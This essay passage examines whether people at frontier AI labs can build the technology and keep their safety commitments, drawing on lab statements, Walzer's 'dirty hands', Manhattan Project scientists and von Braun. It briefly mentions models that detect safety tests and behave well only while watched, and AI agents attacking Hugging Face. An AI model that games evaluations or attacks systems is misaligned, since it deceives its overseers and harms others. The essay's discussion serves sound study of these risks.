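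The open letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). An early count that Mowshowitz reproduced, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8 per cent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. A week later, the congressman Josh Gottheimer put the total number of signatories above 1,300. The signatories were thus a small minority of staff, though support was strong among senior leaders.

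These people know the pressure at first hand, so their testimony is valuable. They also have a reason to emphasise it, because pressure from rivals gives a company an excuse for going fast. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that it was "softpedaling" those dangers. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

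Laboratories that wanted to slow down together would also face a legal problem, because an agreement among competitors to hold back products can look like an illegal restriction of output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter laboratories from cooperating on safety even when doing so is clearly beneficial. He wanted the US government to issue guidance and create legal safe harbours. Anthropic had asked regulators for such guidance in 2024.

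### Safety work that survives because it is cheap

A laboratory gives up very little by endorsing a statement. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued early in 2026 that laboratories would talk about wanting to pause as long as the talk required little sacrifice.

His argument covers everything a laboratory does in the name of safety, including its research, internal rules, public positions and employees' picture of themselves. He accepts that much of this is sincere and has some influence. But whenever any of it seriously conflicts with the laboratory's power or its progress in AI, he expects the laboratory to weaken or abandon it. Small research projects go ahead, while a project that needs a large share of the computers does not get them. He gives the example of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which did not receive the computing power the company had promised it.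 Employees stay if they can convince themselves that each new decision is responsible, and the others leave or lose their jobs. All this can happen without anyone planning it, and the leaders may believe everything they say.

Ruthenis asked whether any laboratory had made a real sacrifice for safety in the previous four years. The only case he could think of was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was still unresolved. He expected one of four results. Anthropic might give in at once, or the government might compel it by law, in which case most of its staff would be upset but stay. It might seem to win and then gradually yield to quiet pressure, or it might hold out and the government would destroy it.

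He also described two results that would improve his opinion of the company. In the first, Anthropic would keep the partnership on its own terms and the Pentagon would not wear it down later, though he admitted that outsiders might not be able to tell. In the second, the partnership would end and Anthropic would be badly hurt, but it would survive and remain at the frontier. The president's order to federal agencies brought the partnership closer to such an end, and the company was still at the frontier when it listed its shares.

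The tests matter because the theory could otherwise explain almost any outcome. If a laboratory makes a sacrifice and benefits from the publicity, Ruthenis can say that it gave up little. If it collapses instead, it is no longer a frontier lab and so does not count as an exception. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the pursuit of power often leaves choices open. A company may have several ways to grow, none clearly better than the others, and its people's values can then decide which it takes.

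The most developed reply came from someone who seemed to work inside a laboratory. This person agreed that safety work could not cut far into capabilities work, but thought that laboratories guard their time more closely than any other resource. In their account, researchers hate safety reviews that delay a release. They mind much less if safety teams take 5 per cent of the computers, and less still if those teams do good work out of the way. At a laboratory that spent $10 billion a year on computing, 5 per cent would be $500 million, which would pay for a great deal of research. A 5 per cent delay to a one-year project would be only 18 days, but a rival might release first in that time.

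A critic answered that safety teams which never delay a release mainly protect the company's reputation, and that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team after it claimed 20 per cent of the company's computing power, enough to affect the schedule. The defender of trades that require little sacrifice conceded that this reflected badly on OpenAI, but thought the broken promise had also hurt the company, which would have done better to promise less and keep its word. The defender argued that good research would still be useful even if it brought the company some favourable publicity.

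Both sides expect laboratories to protect their release dates. They disagree about how much of the problem researchers can solve while laboratories compete. A well-funded team might find a reliable way to detect deception in AI models without delaying any releases. But if the team found deception in a new model a week before its launch, someone would have to decide whether to delay the launch, and a larger research budget would not help.

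## The view that committed people can take part and stay committed

Defenders of taking part think it matters a great deal who decides whether to delay a launch. They say that people differ, and that power brings out traits they already have. They also argue that careful builders improve the outcome if somebody will build the technology anyway, and that changing a rule after learning more is good judgement. A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others.

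### Whether power reveals character

Robert Caro, biographer of US president Lyndon Johnson, argues that power reveals what a person wanted to do all along. A politician on the way up hides whatever would lose him support, and can act on it once he has power. Johnson voted against civil rights bills for about twenty years while his career depended on the South, then got the Civil Rights Act of 1964 through Congress in his first year as president. In Caro's account, Johnson already had his convictions and waited for the chance to act on them, unlike Yudkowsky's young revolutionary, who means well but changes after he wins.

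Power could reveal character and still make conduct worse on average. Suppose ten founders each keep 90 per cent of their promises while they depend on other people's trust. Once they are powerful enough not to need that trust, five keep 98 per cent and five keep 62 per cent. The average falls to 80 per cent, as it would if power corrupted founders, but half of them have become more reliable and the rest may never have cared about keeping their promises.

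The claim that power reveals character needs evidence from before a founder had power, because after he behaves badly anyone can say he was always like that. His earlier conduct in small matters, where he had nothing to gain, should predict his later conduct much better if power reveals character than if power corrupts it. Psychologists have tested a version of this prediction by measuring how central morality is to people's sense of themselves and then giving them power.

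Founders can also show commitment through a costly signal, a sacrifice that someone uncommitted would not make. Amodei writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they do, it will be good evidence that they are not motivated by greed, though weaker evidence about whether they want power, because they can give away most of their money and still control the company.

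### The argument from what would happen otherwise

The fullest defence of building the technology also comes from Amodei. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls asking himself early on whether to work in the field at all. Some people pictured AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, but he thought the builders' choices changed the odds. He does not set out his case as a formal argument, but its premises are roughly these:

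1. If a careful company stays out, others will build powerful AI nearly as fast.
2. The danger depends heavily on how the builders go about it.
3. A careful company at the frontier would build more safely than whoever took its place, and would lead its rivals to take more care.
4. Those benefits are larger than the harm the company does by speeding up the race.
5. The company will stay careful under the pressures of the frontier.

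If these premises are all true, careful people reduce the total danger by taking part. Defenders often leave the last premise unstated, which is the one that people who blame power or competition deny.

In his January essay, Amodei argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that people were probably bound to find it once they had invented the transistor. He also argued that authoritarian states would carry on if every company in the democracies stopped, and he saw no way to persuade them otherwise. This makes it likely that somebody would build the technology eventually. It gives less support to the claim the argument needs, that others would build it nearly as fast. A careful company that brought the dangerous stage forward by two years would bear considerable responsibility for doing so, even if that stage was inevitable.

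Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" for a careful company's influence on its rivals, not for a rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals then have reasons to copy it. They can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they may lose recruits to it if they lag behind. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

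The best-known example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules tying the development and release of models to safety measures. According to the introduction to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic was already hoping for a race to the top in such policies in 2023. Amodei later said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies had all followed within a few months. The British government was asking companies for their safety policies at about the same time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. But even CA23 (2026), who calls the company's strategy "deeply flawed" in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

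Recruits and journalists can reward only what they can see. A published policy is visible and fairly cheap to copy, while a rival that matched a three-month delay would lose three months of sales. The race to the top is therefore likely to spread documents and techniques faster than restraint.

Some invented figures show how the premises combine. Suppose the chance of disaster would be 20 per cent without the careful company. With it, there is a 30 per cent chance that the careful company builds powerful AI first, with a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and its example lowers its rivals' risk to 18 per cent. The overall chance of disaster is then 15.6 per cent. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work and raises every risk by a third, the overall chance is 20.8 per cent, and the company has done harm. The company's benefit is cancelled out if the competition raises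 every risk by about 28 per cent, or by only about 18 per cent if its rivals ignore its example. Nobody can measure these quantities well, so the decision depends largely on the judgement of people who already want to build.

### Tallinn's defence of investing

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who regards AI as a threat to humanity, applied similar reasoning to investing. He put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, backed DeepMind early and led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's 2023 interview with him, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. By then he thought the plan had failed, because the laboratories he had funded were worried in private but had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start,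 because he welcomed a laboratory focused on safety but also saw founding another competitor as "proliferation".

Tallinn has since defended investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the beginning. His giving grows with his wealth, and he thinks the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly.

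He made these investments hoping that his money would make the companies more careful. The later defence assumes that his money made little difference to them. If other investors would have supplied the same sum, he did little harm by investing, but he cannot have bought much influence either. The good he does must then come mainly from the grants he funds with the proceeds.

Critics often ask why someone who fears AI invests in it. Tallinn accepts that the question is fair when applied to whole policies instead of single acts. His own investment may have changed nothing, but if everyone who reasons as he does invests because the others will, together they may supply much of the money and respectability that a new laboratory needs. He says he is open to a better policy, and concedes that this one works badly if powerful AI arrives very soon, because shares in private companies are hard to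 sell.

The computer engineer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or get involved in work that he thought raised the danger, and he worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn, who did invest, replied that he had also hesitated over signalling approval, but that it was not obvious to him that declining would have made the world better. He may be right about the money, since another investor could have provided it, but nobody could have replaced Dai's independence as a critic.

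### Objections and replies

Any company can use this argument. A founder who thinks the existing laboratories are careless can use it to start another, and someone who thinks hers is careless can use it to start the next. If five laboratories each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), calls the argument the excuse that leaders of AI companies give for pursuing something they admit might destroy humanity. They say they cannot stop the race to build it but can take part more safely than their competitors.

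Defenders can reply that although any company can argue that it is more careful than its rivals, the argument may be true of only some. A company can provide evidence of its care by accepting commercial losses to be cautious. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that in October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. The company had its Mythos-class models in February but held back general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought this had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

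Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine examples to the contrary, including Anthropic's enormous computing deals and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that Amodei's nine decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Both men chose their own examples, so neither list establishes how careful Anthropic is compared with its rivals.

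Amodei largely concedes the objection about speed, writing that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Part of his defence, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment, meaning whether they do what their makers intend, to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn much more from current models. On this account, a laboratory could lose little by hurrying through the early years and being cautious later.

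The plan works only if the laboratory can slow down when it needs to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

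CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use when it reaches the most capable AI it can control, so most of the extra year or two would have to come from governments or from an agreement among rivals. If neither provided that time, a company that had sped up the early years would have made the problem worse.

The argument also has no stopping point. If a laboratory thinks its next model has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its nearest rival's would have a 50 per cent chance, the argument still supports going ahead, as it would at 80 per cent against 90. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That promise must rest on some other principle, since stopping would leave rivals free to continue. He does not say what evidence would convince him, and the people who would have to judge that evidence own a large part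 of the company.

Individuals can set their own limits. One employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 has described a list of conditions for resigning, which they began before taking the job. Under their rules, pay and pledged donations do not count as reasons to stay. Yudkowsky recommended a similar approach of deciding in advance. But most of the list remains private, so nobody else can tell whether events have met its conditions.

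### Changing a rule after learning more

Amodei thinks that if a laboratory publishes fixed conditions for stopping, they will become less useful over time. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, draws on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary rules. He warns that a company that fixes its safety requirements too early may spend 95 per cent of its effort on ones that turn out to matter little, while its list leaves out some of the biggest dangers.

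Breaking a rule can therefore serve its purpose. For example, a laboratory might promise in 2023 to run a certain test for twelve weeks before every release. By 2026, its models might detect the test and behave well while it lasts, so the results no longer show how they behave at other times. If the laboratory replaces it with four weeks of better tests, it breaks its promise but makes its models safer. Someone who read only the policy would see that the laboratory had cut testing by two thirds.

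Amodei's views have moved towards more restraint. In January 2026, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By June he wanted governments to have the power to block dangerous models, and in September he wrote that companies must slow down. His reasons for the last change were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. This is roughly what learning from evidence should look like, because both developments were recent, other people could examine them, and a slower pace might cost his company money. That cost may be small, however, because he asked for limits on his rivals too and wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

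Anthropic has also loosened some of its rules, including a commitment to slow or stop unilaterally. Amodei defends this as necessary flexibility. He may be right, but a company that is free to change its rules as it learns can also change them when it has only persuaded itself that it should.

### Doing wrong and staying committed

People can also break a rule while still believing in it. The German sociologist Max Weber discussed this problem in his 1919 lecture "Politics as a Vocation", which contrasts an ethic of conviction, under which a person does what is right and leaves the results to God, with an ethic of responsibility, under which she must answer for the foreseeable results of her actions. Under the ethic of responsibility, someone who left AI to careless people to avoid doing wrong herself would share the blame for what they built.

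Weber did not think responsibility excused everything. He admired the mature politician who reaches a point where he says "Here I stand; I can do no other." The American political theorist Michael Walzer complained that Weber never suggested where that point might be. The argument for building AI also leaves that point unspecified.

Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, asks what becomes of a good person who accepts such responsibility. In one of his examples, a candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. The candidate wonders whether he is tempted for the sake of the cause or only for his career, and whether such deals will prevent him from achieving what he is running for. Walzer thinks the candidate's supporters should hope he makes the deal, and that they want him in particular to make it because he knows it is wrong.

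Walzer's other example is a leader who wins office on a promise to end a colonial war. The leader has always believed that torture is wrong in every case, but he orders the torture of a rebel who probably knows where his comrades have hidden bombs. Walzer holds that the leader may have done what he ought to do and is still guilty. He calls this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

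A utilitarian would object that an act cannot be both right and wrong. If the torture saved the most lives, the leader has nothing to be guilty of, although feeling guilty may be useful because it makes leaders slow to break rules. Walzer answers that people who fully accepted this explanation would probably stop feeling guilty, so the guilt depends on believing they really did wrong. He gives the example of a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks, so nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. This may properly comfort a soldier who thinks the execution is just but hates killing. If it comforts a soldier who thinks the prisoner is innocent, he cannot have held that belief very seriously.

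On Walzer's account, a person can compromise without becoming corrupt. She has dirty hands if she still holds the commitment and knows that she has broken it, but she is corrupt if she has lost the commitment. Two founders might accept the same investment from a government that jails its critics. One tells her staff that taking the money is wrong but that the laboratory would fail without it, and explains what she will do to limit the harm. The other talks herself out of her objection by deciding that the government is not so bad. Their companies' financial records would look identical, but the second founder would probably find the next such investment easier to accept.

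Guilt is easy to fake, and Walzer distrusted leaders who tell everyone how much they suffer for doing their duty, because they alone decide how much suffering is enough. He wanted other people to help express and limit that guilt. For a laboratory, this could mean admitting the wrong in public, compensating anyone it harmed and giving outsiders a say in the next decision. So8res makes a related demand, that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

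Amodei fits Walzer's description only in part. He admits to many mistakes and told Calvin he took responsibility for some of them. But he presents the decision to build as right, while Walzer's leader believes his decision was itself a wrong he had to commit. Tallinn, who invests and calls the criticism fair, may be closer to it.

The comparison with politics also has a weakness. Walzer's candidate asked people to support him, so they can fairly expect him to try to win, but nobody elected the founders of a laboratory to take risks on humanity's behalf. The founders might appeal instead to a "supreme emergency", a danger so close and so terrible that leaders may override rules that normally bind them. The idea comes from Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* connects it with dirty hands. This appeal is less convincing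 from people whose work helped to bring the danger closer.

### Conduct that would count against the view

A laboratory that races only because others will not stop should agree to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. Refusing would undermine its main justification for building the technology. It should also want laws that bind everyone, since these would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Opposing one badly written bill would prove little, but a laboratory that repeatedly worked to weaken such laws while calling for them in public would be hard to defend.

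The claim that a careful company can influence its rivals would fail if the rivals' practices did not improve, or if the careful company kept lowering its own standards to match theirs. A company that changes its rules because it is honestly learning should sometimes find that the old rules were too lax, even when a stricter rule would delay a profitable product. If a laboratory repeatedly loosened its rules shortly before the old ones would have applied, and gave its reasons only afterwards, learning would be a poor explanation for the changes.

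A leader's account of her past compromises is also informative. If she once called an act wrong, she might later give good reasons for thinking she was mistaken. If she gave none and insisted there was never anything to regret, she would resemble the politician Walzer describes, who pretends that his hands are clean.

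## The view that one must refuse or leave, and what became of those who did

Walzer's politician does wrong for a good cause and stays decent by remembering that it was wrong. Some people doubt that anyone can keep remembering this for years while working on a project that pays her salary and takes up most of her waking hours. They expect her to start treating the project's needs as good reasons for what she does, and conclude that she can keep her commitment only by refusing the work or by leaving while she still wants to.

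On this view, changing one's mind gets harder with time. Someone who turns down a laboratory's offer gives up only the prospect of a job. If she accepts, three years later she may have unvested shares, skills that only a handful of companies pay well for, and a long record of defending the work to her friends. Deciding that the work was wrong would put all of these at risk, so she has a strong motive to avoid that conclusion. If the view is right, people whose reason for joining disappears will rarely leave, and will find another reason to stay.

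Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, applied this view even to people who join a frontier lab to make its models safer. Managers can order them to do work they never signed up for, and they must comply or lose their jobs. Ellen also thought that long hours with colleagues on the same payroll cloud their judgement about safety. Their methods make the models easier to sell, and their presence helps the company recruit idealists and reassure politicians. The evidence for clouded judgement was thin. Ellen mentioned a lab researcher who offered to read an outline of the control problem but never did, perhaps because of a busy job. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, replied that a job at a lab, even outside the safety teams, could be the best step for some of its readers.

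### The atomic bomb after the German threat

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, because they feared that Germany would build one first. That reason was gone before they had finished the work, so the project is a good test of the view that one must refuse or leave.

A few physicists refused from the start to work on the atomic bomb. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, turned down an invitation to join the British team. Franco Rasetti, an old colleague of Enrico Fermi, also declined, and later took up the study of fossils. Neither refusal seems to have slowed the project.

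Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, found the idea of an atomic bomb abhorrent, but by November 1939 he feared a German one more, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He reasoned that Hitler would not dare use his bomb if Britain had one too. Early in 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb.

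*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", describes how he lost his reasons for working on the bomb. At a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr talked to Rotblat about the arms race that Bohr expected after the war. When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb programme, he asked to go home. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of spying. He showed that it was largely invented, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

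Rotblat is often called the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds, for example in Holdren's obituary, *Retrospective*. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) reports a more complicated account by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown. Brown thinks Rotblat was partly pushed out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and in December 1944, when the British and Americans were quarrelling over French scientists who wanted to go home to Paris, the head of the British team had an interest in removing everyone who was not British. Brown also points out that Rotblat spent several years after the war teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British atomic programme.

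Even Rotblat, who is famous for leaving Los Alamos, stayed for eight months after Groves's remark, until almost nothing remained of his reason for being there. In a 1998 interview, which one of Wellerstein's readers quotes, Rotblat said he had realised soon after arriving that the Germans could hardly match the American effort. He stayed because they might have found a short cut.

Rotblat wondered why other scientists with the same motive had not left too. The reason he heard most often was curiosity: people wanted to see whether their calculations would prove correct, and they put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they said so. Rotblat believed these groups together were a minority, and that most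 scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used.

Only some of this is moral corruption. Curiosity and fear for a career are pressures that come with a position. Saving lives was a new moral reason, and a scientist who found it convincing may have honestly changed his mind about what the bomb was for. If Rotblat was right about the majority, they had no commitment to lose. He relied on conversations spread over decades, so his account cannot show how many people belonged in each group.

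Early in 1945 Robert Wilson, a pacifist before the war who had become head of the research division at Los Alamos, put up notices there for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. He described it in 1982 in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers, but came anyway and dominated the discussion. About 20 people argued about why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer reminded them that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to organise the United Nations. He argued that if nobody had demonstrated the bomb by then, those governments would be planning the peace without knowing about the weapon most likely to destroy it, and the military might keep it secret afterwards. The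 group agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it.

In the interview, Wilson called this conclusion a "rationalization". It had some merit, since governments could not control a weapon they had never heard of. But their delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first test. The scientists had justified their hurry by this deadline, and they kept working after it passed, as they had after the German threat ended.

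Wilson regretted not leaving when Germany surrendered. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981), he said he would like to think that he could have walked away then, and that he could not understand why he had not. He recalled that leaving was not an idea people were considering. After the war he refused any work that required a security clearance, according to Hiroshima & Nagasaki Remembered's *Robert Wilson (1914-2000)*. He still built costly machines, and later directed the building of Fermilab, a huge particle accelerator near Chicago that did no secret research.

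### Objecting without leaving

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence the use of the bomb while keeping their jobs. By 1945 they had finished most of their work, so they had more time to think than their colleagues at Los Alamos, but less power to delay the project.

On 1 June 1945, a government committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist James Franck had agreed to join the project on condition that he could put his views to senior officials before anyone used the bomb. He now led a committee of seven that included Leo Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. In *The Franck Report*, dated 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island before using it in war. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust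 needed for international control and start an arms race. They also warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs "within ten years" (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report*, 2017), and the Soviet Union tested one four years later.

Franck took the report to Washington, but the secretary of war was unavailable, so he left it with an assistant. Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, then advised the government that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war, and the government kept to its plan.

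Szilard had helped start the project in 1939 by persuading Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb. In July 1945 he wrote a petition to President Truman, which he and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed. They asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility involved. An earlier, more strongly worded draft had attracted fewer signatures. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer discouraged the physicist Edward Teller from circulating the petition. Groves held on to it until 1 August, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

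The laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, also polled 150 of its scientists that month. Only 15 per cent wanted the armed forces to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender before full use. That wording was vague enough for some officials to read it as support for bombing a city.

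These people had kept their commitments inside the project, which counts against the claim that nobody can. But they had almost no effect on the decision. They depended on the chain of command to deliver their objections, and the people in that chain wanted to use the bomb.

### Wernher von Braun's bargain

The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had wanted to send people into space since he was a teenager. As a student he joined an amateur club in Berlin that launched small rockets from a disused ammunition dump and was always short of money. At the end of 1932, when he was 20, the German army offered to pay for his doctoral research if he did it in secret. He accepted, and Hitler came to power a few weeks later. The army later funded a vast research centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, where von Braun led the development of the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile.

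Two books by the historian Michael Neufeld, *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995) and *Von Braun* (2007), describe what followed. Von Braun joined the Nazi party in 1937 and the SS in 1940, each time after officials asked him to. From the autumn of 1943, concentration camp prisoners built the V-2 missile in tunnels near Nordhausen, where at first they also slept. Von Braun visited the tunnels many times. In August 1944 he wrote to a manager there that he had gone to the Buchenwald camp to look for skilled prisoners. Neufeld estimates that V-2 attacks killed about 5,000 people and that about twice as many prisoners died producing the missile.

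Refusing would have been dangerous by then. The Gestapo arrested von Braun in March 1944, partly because he had said that he would rather build a spaceship than a weapon, and his superiors had trouble getting him released. Refusing had been much safer in 1932, and even in 1935 Willy Ley, a leading member of the same club who disliked the new regime, was able to leave Germany. Ley never built a large rocket. He became a popular science writer in the United States, where von Braun arrived ten years later to build missiles for the American army. The two men worked together on magazine articles that helped popularise spaceflight. Von Braun later directed the development of the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon in 1969.

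Neufeld compares von Braun with Faust, who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge and power. But von Braun may not have lost an ethical commitment, because it is hard to find one he had held. He wrote after the war that he and his friends had felt no scruples about the possible misuse of their rockets and had mainly wondered how to get the most money out of the army. He came from a conservative, nationalist family in which working for the army was respectable. His devotion to spaceflight never wavered, and he seems most like a man who had always put it first.

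When von Braun accepted an army grant as a student in 1932, he did not agree to pick workers from a concentration camp. If the idea would have horrified him then, he lost over the next twelve years an ordinary decency that he had never needed to put into words. No surviving evidence can show whether it would have. His case does show that keeping to a mission is poor evidence of good character, since anyone who checked only whether he still pursued his original purpose would have found nothing wrong.

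### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns most of what it knows. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. Many of his colleagues had joined because they believed that careful builders improve the outcome, an argument he was rejecting.

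Coxon's accusations against Anthropic were narrower than the reaction to them suggested. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would, because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. That would be motivated reasoning, but he had worked at Anthropic for only about four months, or less according to some critics, which is a short time to judge how colleagues reach their conclusions.

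Coxon resigned two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. Leaving then cost him those shares, which is evidence that he was sincere, and his timing fits well with the view that one must refuse or leave. He still has a financial interest in the industry, however, because he owns shares in OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that the company had no plan yet to "solve alignment for superintelligence" and that it was not clearly on course to do so. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at the company, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

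These replies are some evidence against the claim that insiders lose their judgement. If salaries and shares blinded people to the danger, the senior staff, who usually own the most shares, should be the least worried. A company also gains little when its own head of alignment science says it has no plan, which counts against the critics who dismiss the alarm as marketing. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal estimate, and it could be wrong even if he is being frank.

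A person's job could still affect what they think they should do about a danger they see clearly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, observes that Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei held much the same view of the risk but disagreed about whether fear of a less careful competitor justified continuing. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed with him. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, complained that this agreement covered only the diagnosis. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wanted to pace development without halting it. Amodei could hold that view honestly, but it was also the one that allowed his company to keep operating.

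### Who takes the job when someone leaves

A person who leaves on principle may be replaced by someone who lacks those principles. One participant in the discussion of Ellen's essay argued that if a safety-minded candidate refuses a laboratory job, someone less skilled and less concerned will take it, and the organisation's beliefs will shift slightly towards carelessness. The same person thought that even jobs making models more capable could be worthwhile, because managers can dismiss a warning from a safety team more easily than one from a worried engineer. Coxon's experience partly supports this. He worked on capabilities, and his first post had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the best-known earlier resignation from OpenAI. But he got that audience because he quit and because colleagues who had stayed confirmed what he said.

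The objection is strongest where the person who stays can change something. At Los Alamos, scientists' scruples seldom changed the work. Nobody has shown that the bomb became more dangerous because another physicist took over Rotblat's tasks, and Wilson's presence did not change how the government used it. Von Braun's prisoners were no better off under a man who dreamed of space than they would have been under an ordinary weapons engineer. The one benefit of staying came after the war, when scientists who had finished the bomb campaigned successfully for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States. Congress listened to them largely because they had built it.

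Skilled researchers are also a critical resource in Pfeffer and Salancik's sense. A laboratory can fill one empty post in a few weeks, but it could not quickly replace several hundred of its best people if they refused together. Ellen would prefer "less talented sketchy-looking people" to take the jobs, because a laboratory without idealists would find it harder to look responsible. The employees who signed the July statement on pacing AI had this collective power, and they used it to ask for government help without threatening to stop work. A mass refusal at one company would still help its rivals unless their staff joined in.

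People who argue that leaving can achieve something usually cite Rotblat's later life. He moved into medical physics and began campaigning against nuclear weapons. In 1955 he signed a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein that called on scientists to discuss the threat of nuclear war. Two years later he helped organise the first Pugwash conference, named after the Nova Scotia village where it took place. The conferences let scientists from both sides of the Cold War talk privately. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

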